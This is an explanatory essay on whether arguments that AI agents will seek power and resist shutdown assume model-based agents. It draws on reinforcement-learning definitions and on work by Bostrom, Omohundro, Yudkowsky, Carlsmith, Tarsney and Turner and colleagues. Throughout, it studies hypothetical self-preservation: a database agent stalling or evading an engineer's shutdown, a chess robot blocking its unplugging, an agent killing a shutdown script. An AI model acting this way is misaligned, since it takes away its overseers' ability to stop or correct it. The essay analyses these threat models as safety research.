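# Do arguments that AI agents will seek power assume that the agents are model-based?

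## What does it mean for an agent to be "model-based"?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, and that capable AI agents are therefore likely to pursue them whatever their task. Many writers on AI safety conclude that such agents will tend to resist shutdown and seek power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals from their present position. It is less obvious what the thesis assumes about how an agent works inside.

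Suppose a software agent is halfway through moving a company's records into a new database when an engineer messages it to say they will switch it off in ten minutes. Many people expect a sufficiently capable agent to stall or find some way around the engineer, because it can't finish moving the records, or do nearly any other task, once it is off. If that argument depends on the agent foreseeing this, it doesn't apply to a system that never predicts what shutdown would lead to, and engineers could at least try to check for such predictions. If a habit learned in training could produce the same behavior, a lack of foresight would be no reason to think that an agent won't resist shutdown.

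The term "model-based" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act. Researchers in the field use it in several incompatible ways.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process. For a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the state is the robot's situation, meaning which room it is in and whether it is on. The actions are the things it can do in that state, such as going through a particular door. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number, in this case the amount of dirt it collected. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, whether a programmer wrote that rule or training produced it.

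*Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), defines a Markov decision process by six items: the states, the actions, a transition function that gives the chance of each next state after each action, a reward function, the chances of starting in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action.

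The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count, with a reward $k$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^k$. Suppose the robot is in the hall, with doors to the kitchen and the bedroom. The kitchen holds 4 units of dirt, but the owner is there and always switches the robot off once the floor is clean. The bedroom holds only 1 unit but leads to the living room, which holds 5, and the round ends after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bedroom route is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, compared with 4 for the kitchen. The kitchen is worth more if $\gamma$ is below 0.6, and the best policy then sends the robot there even though it will be switched off.

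Totals of this kind are action values. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}[Q^{\pi}(s',a')]\big],$$

which breaks the value of an action into the reward it brings now and the discounted value of wherever it leads.

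### Two ways to learn the same route

Textbooks distinguish model-based from model-free reinforcement learning by how the learner arrives at a good policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes model-based reinforcement learning as explicitly learning or using a predictive model of the environment to plan or to improve the policy. It describes model-free reinforcement learning as getting a policy or values directly from experience, without constructing such a model.

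A model-based robot would learn that the kitchen door leads to the owner and the owner to the off switch, that the bedroom leads to the living room, and how much dirt lies in each room. It could then work out 4 and 5.5 by arithmetic. A model-free robot would try both doors on many evenings and nudge a stored number after each attempt. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, the nudge is

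$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The next state $s'$ appears in this formula only so that the learner can look up a number for it. The learner then throws it away. After enough evenings the table holds something close to 4 for the kitchen door and 5.5 for the bedroom door, and not a word about owners or switches.

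Both robots now take the bedroom door, so an observer in the hall could not tell them apart. But suppose the household stops using the living room, and someone carries each robot in there so that it finds the floor already clean. The model-based robot revises one fact, recalculates, and goes to the kitchen on its next round. The model-free robot still has 5.5 in its table for the bedroom door. It has to make the trip to the clean living room itself, probably many times, before that number falls far enough to change its route.

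Psychologists have run this test on animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removed the lever and made the pellets nauseating to some of the rats. When they returned the lever, now disconnected from the dispenser, those rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. A year later Adams found that rats trained with 500 rewarded presses instead of 100 kept pressing even after the pellets had been made nauseating to them. The usual interpretation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats with less training used their knowledge of what the lever produced, while the others pressed out of habit.

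### Where the definitions part

The vacuum robot that plans has a component that makes predictions, it consults that component before choosing, and it has information somewhere inside it about what leads to what. Real systems can have some of these features without the others, and researchers disagree about which of them "model-based" should refer to.

The most literal criterion is that the agent has a separate component for making predictions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as two stages, first estimating the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then running a planning algorithm on the estimate. Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics. An agent with a model can predict what would follow from any action in any state, as often as it likes, while an agent without one has to continue from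 the state its last action led to. They then reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that combine a model with a stored policy or value function covering all states. AlphaZero qualifies, although its designers supplied the rules of its board games and it learned only how to play well. A system that learns a model of its surroundings and plans afresh at every step, without storing a general solution, does not qualify. This definition is sensible for sorting algorithms but awkward for the shutdown question, because the excluded system is about as close as an algorithm gets to thinking ahead.

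Many model-based systems do not plan at the moment they choose an action. Dyna, a classic design from around 1990, learns a model and uses it between real actions to generate simulated experience, from which it updates a table of values. To choose an action, it just reads the table. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, searches through possible continuations before every move. Moerland and colleagues count both systems as model-based.

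Whether an agent has a model at all can depend on how broadly one defines "model". In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) concede that the distinction between model-based and model-free agents is "not fully unambiguous". They define a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. DQN, the system that learned Atari games from the screen, normally counts as model-free. But it stores past transitions and replays them for further learning, and looking up a stored state and action gives the same result as an accurate deterministic model would. DQN therefore fits their general recipe for model-based learning if one counts this memory as a model. Unlike a model that can generalize, however, the memory has no answer for situations the agent has never met, such as facing shutdown for the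 first time.

Neural networks make the distinction even harder to draw. MuZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, learns a model and searches over it, but the model is trained to predict values and need not reproduce the next board position. Moerland and colleagues also describe a recurrent network called DRC whose designers built in neither a model nor a planner. After training, it performed better when given more computation, as one would expect if it had learned to plan. Its creators called this "model-free planning", which is nearly a contradiction under the textbook distinction.

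Cases like these lead some researchers to the widest criterion, which is information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) counts any approximation of the transition function with bounded error as a world model, including one that an outsider can reconstruct from the agent's policy alone. The paper does not use the term, as others often do, for a network that only represents the current state of its environment. A robot that registers that the owner is in the kitchen, but doesn't predict what would happen if it went in, would not have a world model in this sense. Zhu is more permissive and allows that even an ordinary policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

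A few other definitions serve technical purposes and don't help much with the example of the agent and the engineer. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies "model-based" to methods for problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are known in advance, so the label describes the task, not the agent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls an algorithm model-free if it needs much less storage than the full model would. For a task with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a full table of transitions has 4 million entries and a table of values has 4,000. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) objects that a storage threshold suits learners that keep tables but offers little insight into those that generalize with neural networks. It instead defines a model-free learner as one that has access to its situation only through the numbers that a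 set of candidate functions assigns to it. A network far too small to store every transition in an office computer system would count as model-free under the storage definition, but it could still predict that a process moves no more records once it is switched off.

### Predicting reward and predicting events

"Model" could be defined so broadly that every learner that predicts anything has one, including model-free learners. Majeed (2021) comes close to this definition in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*. He observes that different groups of researchers mean different things by "model", and that a learned value function captures the useful aspects of an environment even though it cannot predict the next state.

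It is fair to use the word this way, since the 5.5 in the vacuum robot's table is a prediction and can turn out wrong. But nearly every reinforcement learning method estimates values of some kind, so this usage makes nearly every learner model-based. Arguments about power-seeking would then assume that agents are model-based, but that assumption would rule out almost no learners.

It also conflates predictions of how much reward an action will bring (value estimates) with predictions of what will happen next (dynamics). The value of 4 attached to the kitchen door is consistent with a future in which the robot collects 4 units and the owner switches it off, and with one in which the robot stays on all evening in a flat with hardly any dirt. A robot acting only on that value therefore cannot be acting on a prediction that it will be switched off.

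van Hasselt and colleagues also note that models may carry knowledge over to new tasks in ways that single-number value predictions do not. If the robot gets a new job, such as finding a lost earring, it is still true and useful to know that the owner in the kitchen ends the round. The 4 and the 5.5 no longer help, because they were predictions about dirt. This matters for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what helps across many goals.

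To foresee the effects of resistance, an agent needs predictions that depend on its own actions. A robot with only passive predictions might forecast from routine that the owner will go to the kitchen at eight, without grasping how its own choice of door alters what the owner does. The knowledge can still be very coarse. Richens and colleagues require a bounded error on every transition in the environment for their theorem, but the agent in the database example needs only two or three facts about processes, engineers and unfinished work.

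### Three readings

With that vocabulary, one can state three views of what the arguments for power-seeking assume.

On the search reading, the arguments that AI agents will seek power apply only to agents that explicitly search over a world model. Such an agent generates possible courses of action, predicts their results and chooses by comparing them. The vacuum robot does this if it predicts the results of both routes before it leaves the hall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's notion of agentic planning, in which a system makes and carries out plans based on models of the world, at least sounds like this kind of search.

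The knowledge reading holds that the arguments need the agent to have learned predictive knowledge that guides its choices, in whatever form, but do not need it to search. Suppose a robot avoids the kitchen because something in its network encodes that the owner there will end the round, and it would change course if the owner moved to the bedroom. This robot satisfies the knowledge reading even if it never compares two routes. The knowledge must guide choice because a network could contain an accurate prediction about shutdown that has no influence on its actions, and such a prediction could not explain any resistance.

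On the optimization reading, a system only has to bring about certain outcomes reliably, by any means. The robot with two numbers in a table qualifies, as long as the flat gets clean. But how demanding this reading is depends on what "reliably" means. Being able to clean any flat for any owner is a much stronger property than cleaning one flat with a fixed routine, and the stronger property may entail predictive knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove roughly this for agents that are competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals.

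Search requires knowledge because an agent needs a model to search over, and people can rarely write that model by hand outside domains such as board games. An agent can also have knowledge without using it to search. Neither search nor knowledge guarantees competence. A robot that plans carefully with a bad map can end up in the wrong place, and one with a perfect map can fail to reach the living room if it looks only one room ahead. The readings therefore don't run in order from strict to lenient, since an agent can search over a model, satisfying both the search and knowledge readings, and still be too inept to satisfy the optimization reading.

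If the arguments require search, they give no reason to expect an agent that doesn't search to resist shutdown, but that doesn't show the agent is safe. The robot with the table evades the off switch every evening, which is a problem for an owner who wants it off early, whatever the explanation. An agent that does search isn't necessarily dangerous either. AlphaZero searches more thoroughly than most systems, but nobody expects it to resist shutdown, because its model covers positions on a board and contains nothing about the computer it runs on or the people who could unplug it.

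## What do the original arguments say the agent must be able to do?

The best-known arguments that AI agents will seek power were originally framed in terms of goals, plans, expectations and rational choice, rather than model-based or model-free learning. To find out which of the three readings they support, we have to find the step that relies on the agent's own abilities and check whether the conclusion still follows without that step.

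### Useful for the goal, pursued by the agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He says that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits that formulation into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as staying in operation, would help achieve a great many goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad notes that many later writers state the thesis as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

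Goal Realization is a claim about goals and the world. The company's records won't reach the new database unless some process moves them, whether that process is a sophisticated agent or a forty-line script. Nobody expects the script to stall the engineer, so the usefulness of staying on does not by itself predict any behavior. Something in the agent has to connect that usefulness to what the agent does, which could be a world model or a habit from training.

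Staying on isn't always useful, either. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. He adds that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular copy need not matter much to them. If a duplicate will resume the migration tomorrow morning, the shutdown delays the job by a few hours. The duplicate can affect the agent's choice only if the agent knows about it.

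Thorstad's own objection to the inference, which has little to do with models, is that an agent can see that power would be useful and still not seek it because other things matter more to it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He also distinguishes ordinary pursuit of power from pursuit that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded, and argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that agents would pursue power in the second way.

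He also mentions, but sets aside, the difficulty that many arguments that artificial agents will pursue what is useful to them assume the agents are well described as having goals and optimizing for them. The question about world models is part of that difficulty. It is separate from the problem in the bank robbery example, since an agent with no scruples may still fail to notice that the bank has money in it.

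### Where the chess robot needs foresight

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case before Bostrom did, and his standard example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to advice: if your goal is good chess, and you play none once you are off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is close to Goal Realization, with "should" added. The advice identifies a good action for a chess robot, but doesn't establish that a given robot will take it, since a robot that doesn't know what its plug does can't follow the advice.

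*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a longer version of the argument that includes the missing detail. It describes a rational robot whose utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot maximizes expected utility, which means that it weights the value of each action's possible outcomes by their probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no games, so this procedure generates the subgoal of staying plugged in.

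The robot's choice depends on what it predicts unplugging will do. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if the roboticist reaches the plug. Blocking the roboticist would work 30% of the time and take effort that the robot values at 10 games. Blocking is then worth $0.3 \times 1000 - 10 = 290$ games and standing aside is worth 0, so the robot blocks. Now suppose the robot has never learned what unplugging does and expects 1,000 wins whatever happens. Blocking is worth 990 and standing aside 1,000, so it lets the roboticist past. The two cases differ only in what the robot expects, because its goal, its procedure for choosing and the actual effect of unplugging are the same in both.

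In Omohundro's story, the robot's subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist also depends on a belief. The robot develops this subgoal if it "believes the roboticist will persist in trying to unplug it".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, spelled out these assumptions on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The article *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. Its example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone who infers that this AI would improve its own cognitive abilities if it could is assuming that it can forecast what happens if it improves itself and if it doesn't. They are also assuming that it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and takes the action it predicts will lead to more of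 them.

Three of those four assumptions are about the agent's forecasts, so the argument doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't make them. The same list fits the database agent if we replace self-improvement with stalling the engineer.

However, none of the four assumptions requires much search. The paperclip maker has to forecast the results of two policies and favor the better one, but it doesn't have to generate and evaluate long sequences of actions. Yudkowsky describes backward chaining, which means working back from a desired outcome to an action, as one way to do consequentialist reasoning. So this passage fits the knowledge reading better than the search reading.

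Bostrom's version of the argument requires agents to recognize their instrumental reasons. He expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to do this, and by intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". If agents didn't recognize these reasons, the argument would show only that they have reasons to survive, not that they would act on them.

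His conclusion relies even more heavily on foresight. He imagines an AI that calculates digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. If it ever expects to get more digits by destroying the human species, he writes, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". Habits, like the numbers in the vacuum robot's table, don't change instantly. A system without predictive knowledge might learn some self-protective behavior in training, but it could not switch like this the first time the opportunity arose.

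### Systems "of any design"

Other passages in Omohundro's work seem to support the optimization reading. Omohundro's web page *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) includes the original paper's abstract, which describes drives that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He calls them drives because they are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he adds that he doesn't care whether engineers build the system from neural nets, production systems, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

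Omohundro's argument does need a world model in some sense, because his "any design" covers only systems that can predict something. In the talk, he explains that engineers may at first bury a system's goals in a complicated algorithm, but that the system will come to see that its future versions will modify themselves and that it had better make its present goals clear to them. He adds the condition that the system can to some degree "model the future effects of its actions" and think them through. So he assumes that the system can predict, which is the knowledge reading, but places very few restrictions on how it does so.

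He then draws on economics to argue that such systems will become more rational over time. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They can drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. A competitor can also exploit these preferences by charging a little for each move.

According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro states it, an agent avoids this sort of exploitation only if it behaves as if it maximized expected utility under some utility function and some subjective probabilities. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but a self-improving AI would examine its own structure and consider every weakness that anyone might exploit later. Omohundro therefore expects it to come close to full economic rationality.

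The theorem includes the words "as if" because it describes patterns of choice, not what produces them. A vacuum robot might take the bedroom door every evening because of two numbers in a table. It has no circular preference between the doors, and one could describe it as maximizing expected utility under suitable probabilities. Consistency doesn't guarantee true beliefs, either. The chess robot that expected 1,000 wins with or without the plug was consistent, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without knowing anything about its off switch.

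The argument that agents will become rational also assumes that they can predict. To repair a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, a system must work out how somebody could exploit it. A system without that ability would repair weaknesses only under pressure from actual competitors, and Omohundro himself says such pressure leaves many weaknesses in place. Bostrom is less convinced than Omohundro that agents have reason to remove every inconsistency. He notes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by holding some incoherent beliefs, and may save itself some effort.

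### Acting as if it had foresight

Yudkowsky's article makes one concession to the optimization reading. He calls a system pseudoconsequentialist if it behaves in some ways as though it chose actions for their consequences, but has no explicit model and makes no explicit forecasts. His main example is natural selection. It is a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, although natural selection foresees nothing. A program that learns to play the video game Pong may likewise just repeat moves that won last time. According to Arbital, reasoning about convergent instrumental strategies "generally relies on at least pseudoconsequentialism". Taken at face value, this means the argument can apply to a system that makes no forecasts.

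It may not predict much about such a system, though. Yudkowsky points out that the Pong program's moves lead to winning only because Pong stays much the same from one game to the next. Similarly, natural selection did not immediately adjust when humans started to use birth control, because human genes reflect what led to reproduction in ancestral environments and carry no information about contraceptives.

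Training may leave the Pong program with no defense against shutdown, just as evolution left genes with no defense against birth control. The program could acquire a habit of protecting its plug only if somebody pulled the plug in some of its training games and some of its moves affected whether that happened. Ordinary games of Pong meet neither condition. Spiders, by contrast, run from a descending shoe because many things have killed spiders over millions of years, and the ones that ran left more descendants.

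Yudkowsky also lists the air conditioner as an artifact that people selected because running it leads to cold air. Air conditioners don't prevent people from turning them off. Their designers chose among machines for their effect on room temperature, and would have rejected a design that stayed on when someone switched it off. Optimizing for an outcome therefore produces behavior that made a difference during the optimization and that the optimizer didn't object to, not every behavior that would serve the outcome.

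Pseudoconsequentialism can thus support Goal Pursuit, but only in situations similar to those that shaped the system. Bostrom's claim is much broader, covering a wide range of situations and supposed to hold even for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky seems to have this broader claim in mind when he discusses specific dangers. He traces strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers to systems that are at least partly consequentialist and also have some understanding of the domains involved, and the Pong program does not understand its domain.

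Another reason he takes little comfort from systems without foresight is that they may develop it. Strong selection for reproduction eventually produced humans, who forecast and plan, and training a machine hard enough on almost anything might also produce foresight. He adds that a system that imitates a planning human must represent the planning internally. If he is right, it would be difficult to remove an AI's foresight while keeping it useful. This is a reason to expect future systems to have predictive knowledge, but it doesn't show that the argument applies to systems that lack it.

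### How close to planning is close enough?

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the most careful of these arguments about what the agent needs. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximization and restricts his argument to systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning the models they plan with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

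Carlsmith's paradigm of planning is the kind of thinking a person does before traveling from New York to San Francisco or cutting down a tree safely. People tend to think of such planning as using a model of how actions cause outcomes to select actions whose outcomes score well on some criteria, which fits the search reading. But Carlsmith also counts a system if what it does is "close enough" to this to justify the same predictions about its behavior. He places no specific constraints on its algorithms or on how it represents anything.

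Carlsmith's standard for planning is broad. A planner need not have an explicit objective function or plan all the time, and observers may be unable to tell that it is planning. It may also consist of parts that don't plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with several programs. One proposes strategies, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen strategy into tasks. Together the programs pursue long-term earnings, although none of them does so alone.

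He also doesn't think that calling a behavior a heuristic rules out planning. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex, unlike booking a flight, but all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, each of which might look like a reflex in isolation.

He counts MuZero, which searches over a learned model, as an agentic planner, along with AlphaZero, AlphaGo and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. He does not count thermostats or forest fires, although a fire brings about much the same result from many different starting points. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, qualifies. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but it is unclear whether it comes close enough to representing their long-term consequences and acting in light of them.

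GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is even harder to classify. Such a system could in principle do something like planning as it produces text, but Carlsmith warns that the text may not show whether it does. Writing out a plan is not enough to count as planning, because a model prompted for an excellent business plan may write one without choosing its words to advance an objective of its own.

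The same distinction applies to strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system's models would let it answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its models cover only the game of Go. A language model might know enough to pass, since text from the internet contains plenty about computers and off switches, but it would also have to use that knowledge in generating its plans.

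Carlsmith argues that we should expect a system to seek power in a given circumstance by default if it would be planning toward a problematic objective there, seeking power would promote that objective, and the models it plans with put it in a position to recognize this. A system that plans but lacks strategic awareness would be something like AlphaGo, while one that doesn't plan might describe the benefits of avoiding shutdown in detail without acting on them.

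Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim and describes how it could fail. An AI that runs an electrical grid might scheme to send power only to town A without ever considering plans to seize control of anything. Training could teach an AI not to consider such plans, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith hopes so but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking an option that is useful according to its own model.

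The claim is also partly a matter of definition. Carlsmith admits that he has tried to build something like the validity of such predictions into his definitions. If a system could recognize that power would help but regularly failed to respond, one might conclude that it wasn't close enough to planning. This protects the claim from counterexamples, but it makes the disputed question whether a particular AI system meets the definitions. The loose resemblance to planning that many systems show may not be enough. Carlsmith names this as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

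### Carlsmith's argument without planning

In a footnote, Carlsmith tries to make the argument without assuming planning, objectives or awareness. He considers a system that behaves in ways that promote a certain type of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances. If we should expect this behavior to generalize to a new circumstance, and seeking power would promote the same type of outcome there, then we should expect the system to seek power.

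This is the purest form of the optimization reading, because it doesn't mention anything inside the system. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on the behavior generalizing, which he finds plausible for systems that training has optimized across enough different circumstances.

Suppose the database agent has completed several hundred migrations, restarting dropped connections, freeing disk space and killing processes that were locking tables. We could describe it as removing whatever stands between the records and the new database, or as applying the usual fix to each of the usual faults. Both descriptions fit every past job, so the track record alone doesn't show which will hold in a new situation. Now suppose an engineer announces a shutdown in ten minutes. If the first description holds, the agent will treat the engineer as another obstacle and look for a way around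 them. If the second holds, the announcement matches no fault the agent knows, and it will carry on working until it is shut down.

The generalization step would have better support if the agent had also overcome many obstacles unlike anything in its training, because a list of known fixes could not explain that success. But the most likely explanation would then be that the agent can work out how an unfamiliar obstacle will affect the job and what would prevent that, which is predictive knowledge that guides choice. Carlsmith similarly notes that a general ability to bring about an outcome may tend to involve or require something like planning and strategic awareness. Stronger evidence for the generalization step therefore makes it less clear that the argument works without assuming the agent has a model.

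Some cases fall in between. Suppose the shutdown procedure begins with a backup script that locks the tables. The agent has killed dozens of scripts that locked tables, so it kills this one, and the shutdown stalls. The agent has resisted shutdown without predicting anything about being off. The optimization reading covers this case, but the knowledge reading doesn't, at least if the knowledge has to be about shutdown. Still, the case gives reason to expect resistance only when a shutdown looks like a familiar fault, not when an engineer sends the agent a message.

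Carlsmith himself raises another problem. If training rewarded the system for the outcome and penalized any unauthorized power-seeking that the trainers could see, the system learned to promote the outcome without visible power-seeking, and one might expect that restraint to generalize too. For example, if an agent has finished several hundred migrations and stopped promptly whenever any of forty engineers told it to, there is little reason to expect it to resist when a forty-first does.

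This reply weakens the present argument more than it weakens the argument from planning. A planner with a good model can notice that power would help in a situation its trainers never thought of, so its restraint in earlier situations is only partly reassuring. If we know nothing about a system except its record, we don't have that reason for suspicion. We would have to argue that in new circumstances the system will still pursue the outcome but no longer show restraint. That could be true, for instance if the trainers could catch only clumsy attempts to gain power, but it needs separate evidence. Carlsmith leaves open how far selection against observed power-seeking would remove the unobserved kind.

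Real learning systems sometimes learn to grab resources without being told to. Carlsmith cites simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to seize blocks and ramps, though he is unsure how much planning to ascribe to them. He is open to a version of the argument that doesn't assume planning, but in 2021 he thought the argument was strongest when it relied, implicitly or explicitly, on the expectation that something like agentic planning will develop.

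### Beliefs in a decision tree

Philosophers have since tried to make precise the argument that agents will pursue power because it is useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about the world, and that behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve those goals. By this definition, a system that has no beliefs about the results of its actions isn't an agent.

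His formal framework represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent follows a strategy with the highest expected utility. The value of a point in the tree is therefore the expected utility of the best strategy available from there.

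Because we don't know what goals an AI will have, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, with no bias toward any outcome. A convergent instrumental goal is then roughly one that an instrumentally rational agent with random final goals would more likely than not pursue.

The migration fits into a small tree. Let $A$ be the outcome in which the records stay half-moved, $B$ the one in which they all reach the new database, and $C$ the one in which they all go back to the old database. Shutdown leads to $A$. If the agent stays on it can bring about any of the three, so

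$$u(\text{off}) = u(A), \qquad u(\text{on}) = \max\{u(A), u(B), u(C)\}.$$

If we ignore ties, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the agent's favorite. With probability 2/3, the favorite is $B$ or $C$, and the agent strictly prefers to stay on. Otherwise, it is indifferent. With ten outcomes instead of three, the probability that it strictly prefers to stay on would be 9/10.

That calculation assumes that the agent has the right tree. Suppose it wrongly believes that all three outcomes will remain open to it after a shutdown. Then $u(\text{off})$ and $u(\text{on})$ are equal for every possible utility function, so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to resist. The framework cannot represent this mistake, because it uses a single set of branches and probabilities to describe both how the world works and what the agent believes. In effect, Tarsney gives the agent an accurate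 world model and asks what a rational agent would do with it.

He does not specify how the agent chooses, so the framework does not require explicit search. But the agent must choose well in every finite decision tree that ends in the given outcomes, and there are infinitely many such trees, so no stored table of responses could cover them all. A real agent that came anywhere near this standard would need a general way to get from a description of its situation to a good choice, and a way to learn that description.

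Tarsney calls expected utility maximization a substantive assumption. He treats it as an account of instrumental rationality that leaves the agent's final goals open. Some writers defend the assumption by arguing that optimization will weed out agents that accept sure losses, which is close to Omohundro's argument, but Tarsney is skeptical of this defense.

He finds that the thesis has limited predictive use even for an ideally rational agent with accurate beliefs. He proves that no notion of power that qualifies as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. For example, the database agent might have to choose between more disk space and wider access permissions, and which gives it more power may depend on what it is trying to do. He expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute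 power.

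## Do the mathematical theorems about power-seeking assume a world model?

Tarsney's framework assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs and derives what it would rationally do. Most earlier theorems about power-seeking come from reinforcement learning and appear to assume much less. They describe a task as a Markov decision process and count the goals for which staying on is better than shutting down. They all include a transition function, which specifies where each action leads, but this does not mean that the agents are model-based, because a mathematician can know where the actions lead without the agent knowing it.

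### Power as an average over goals

Some researchers predicted that intelligent agents would seek resources and resist shutdown, and others replied that this prediction projected human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute with proofs. They took a Markov decision process without its reward function, leaving only the states, actions and transitions. Then they worked out which actions would be optimal under many different reward functions, each assigning a number to every state.

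They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big(R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3) + \dots\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on are the successive states the agent reaches after $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. For each reward function, the formula uses the policy that earns the most reward. It leaves out the reward for $s$ because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. The factor $1-\gamma$ stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

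Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Once the owner has turned the vacuum robot off for good, it counts as receiving the off state's reward at every step. This reward is 1/2 on average, so the power of being off is 1/2. A robot in the bedroom that can stay there, or move to the living room and stay there, can get the higher of the two rooms' rewards. That is 2/3 on average, so the bedroom's power is 2/3.

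These values depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward function that rewards the agent for being off, the off state has more power than any other. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on guessing the agent's goals, so they needed a definition of "most reward functions".

### Counting rearrangements

The theorems consider all the permutations of a reward function, which have the same numbers but assign them to different states. An action "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favor it over the alternative as favor the alternative over it. The paper compares this to a vote. The definition doesn't assume that all the permutations are equally likely to describe a real agent, and the paper warns in a footnote that some may be more likely than others.

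The paper's main example is a small map. If the agent goes left, it reaches a pair of states and can stay put in only one of them. If it goes right, it reaches a similar pair and can stay put in either. Anything the agent could do on the left, it could also do on the right with the names of the states changed. So whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right the better choice, and left can't be better for a majority of reward functions. This is the sense in which keeping options open tends to be optimal. The result holds for every discount factor, but it requires an exact match between the two sets of options, which few environments provide.

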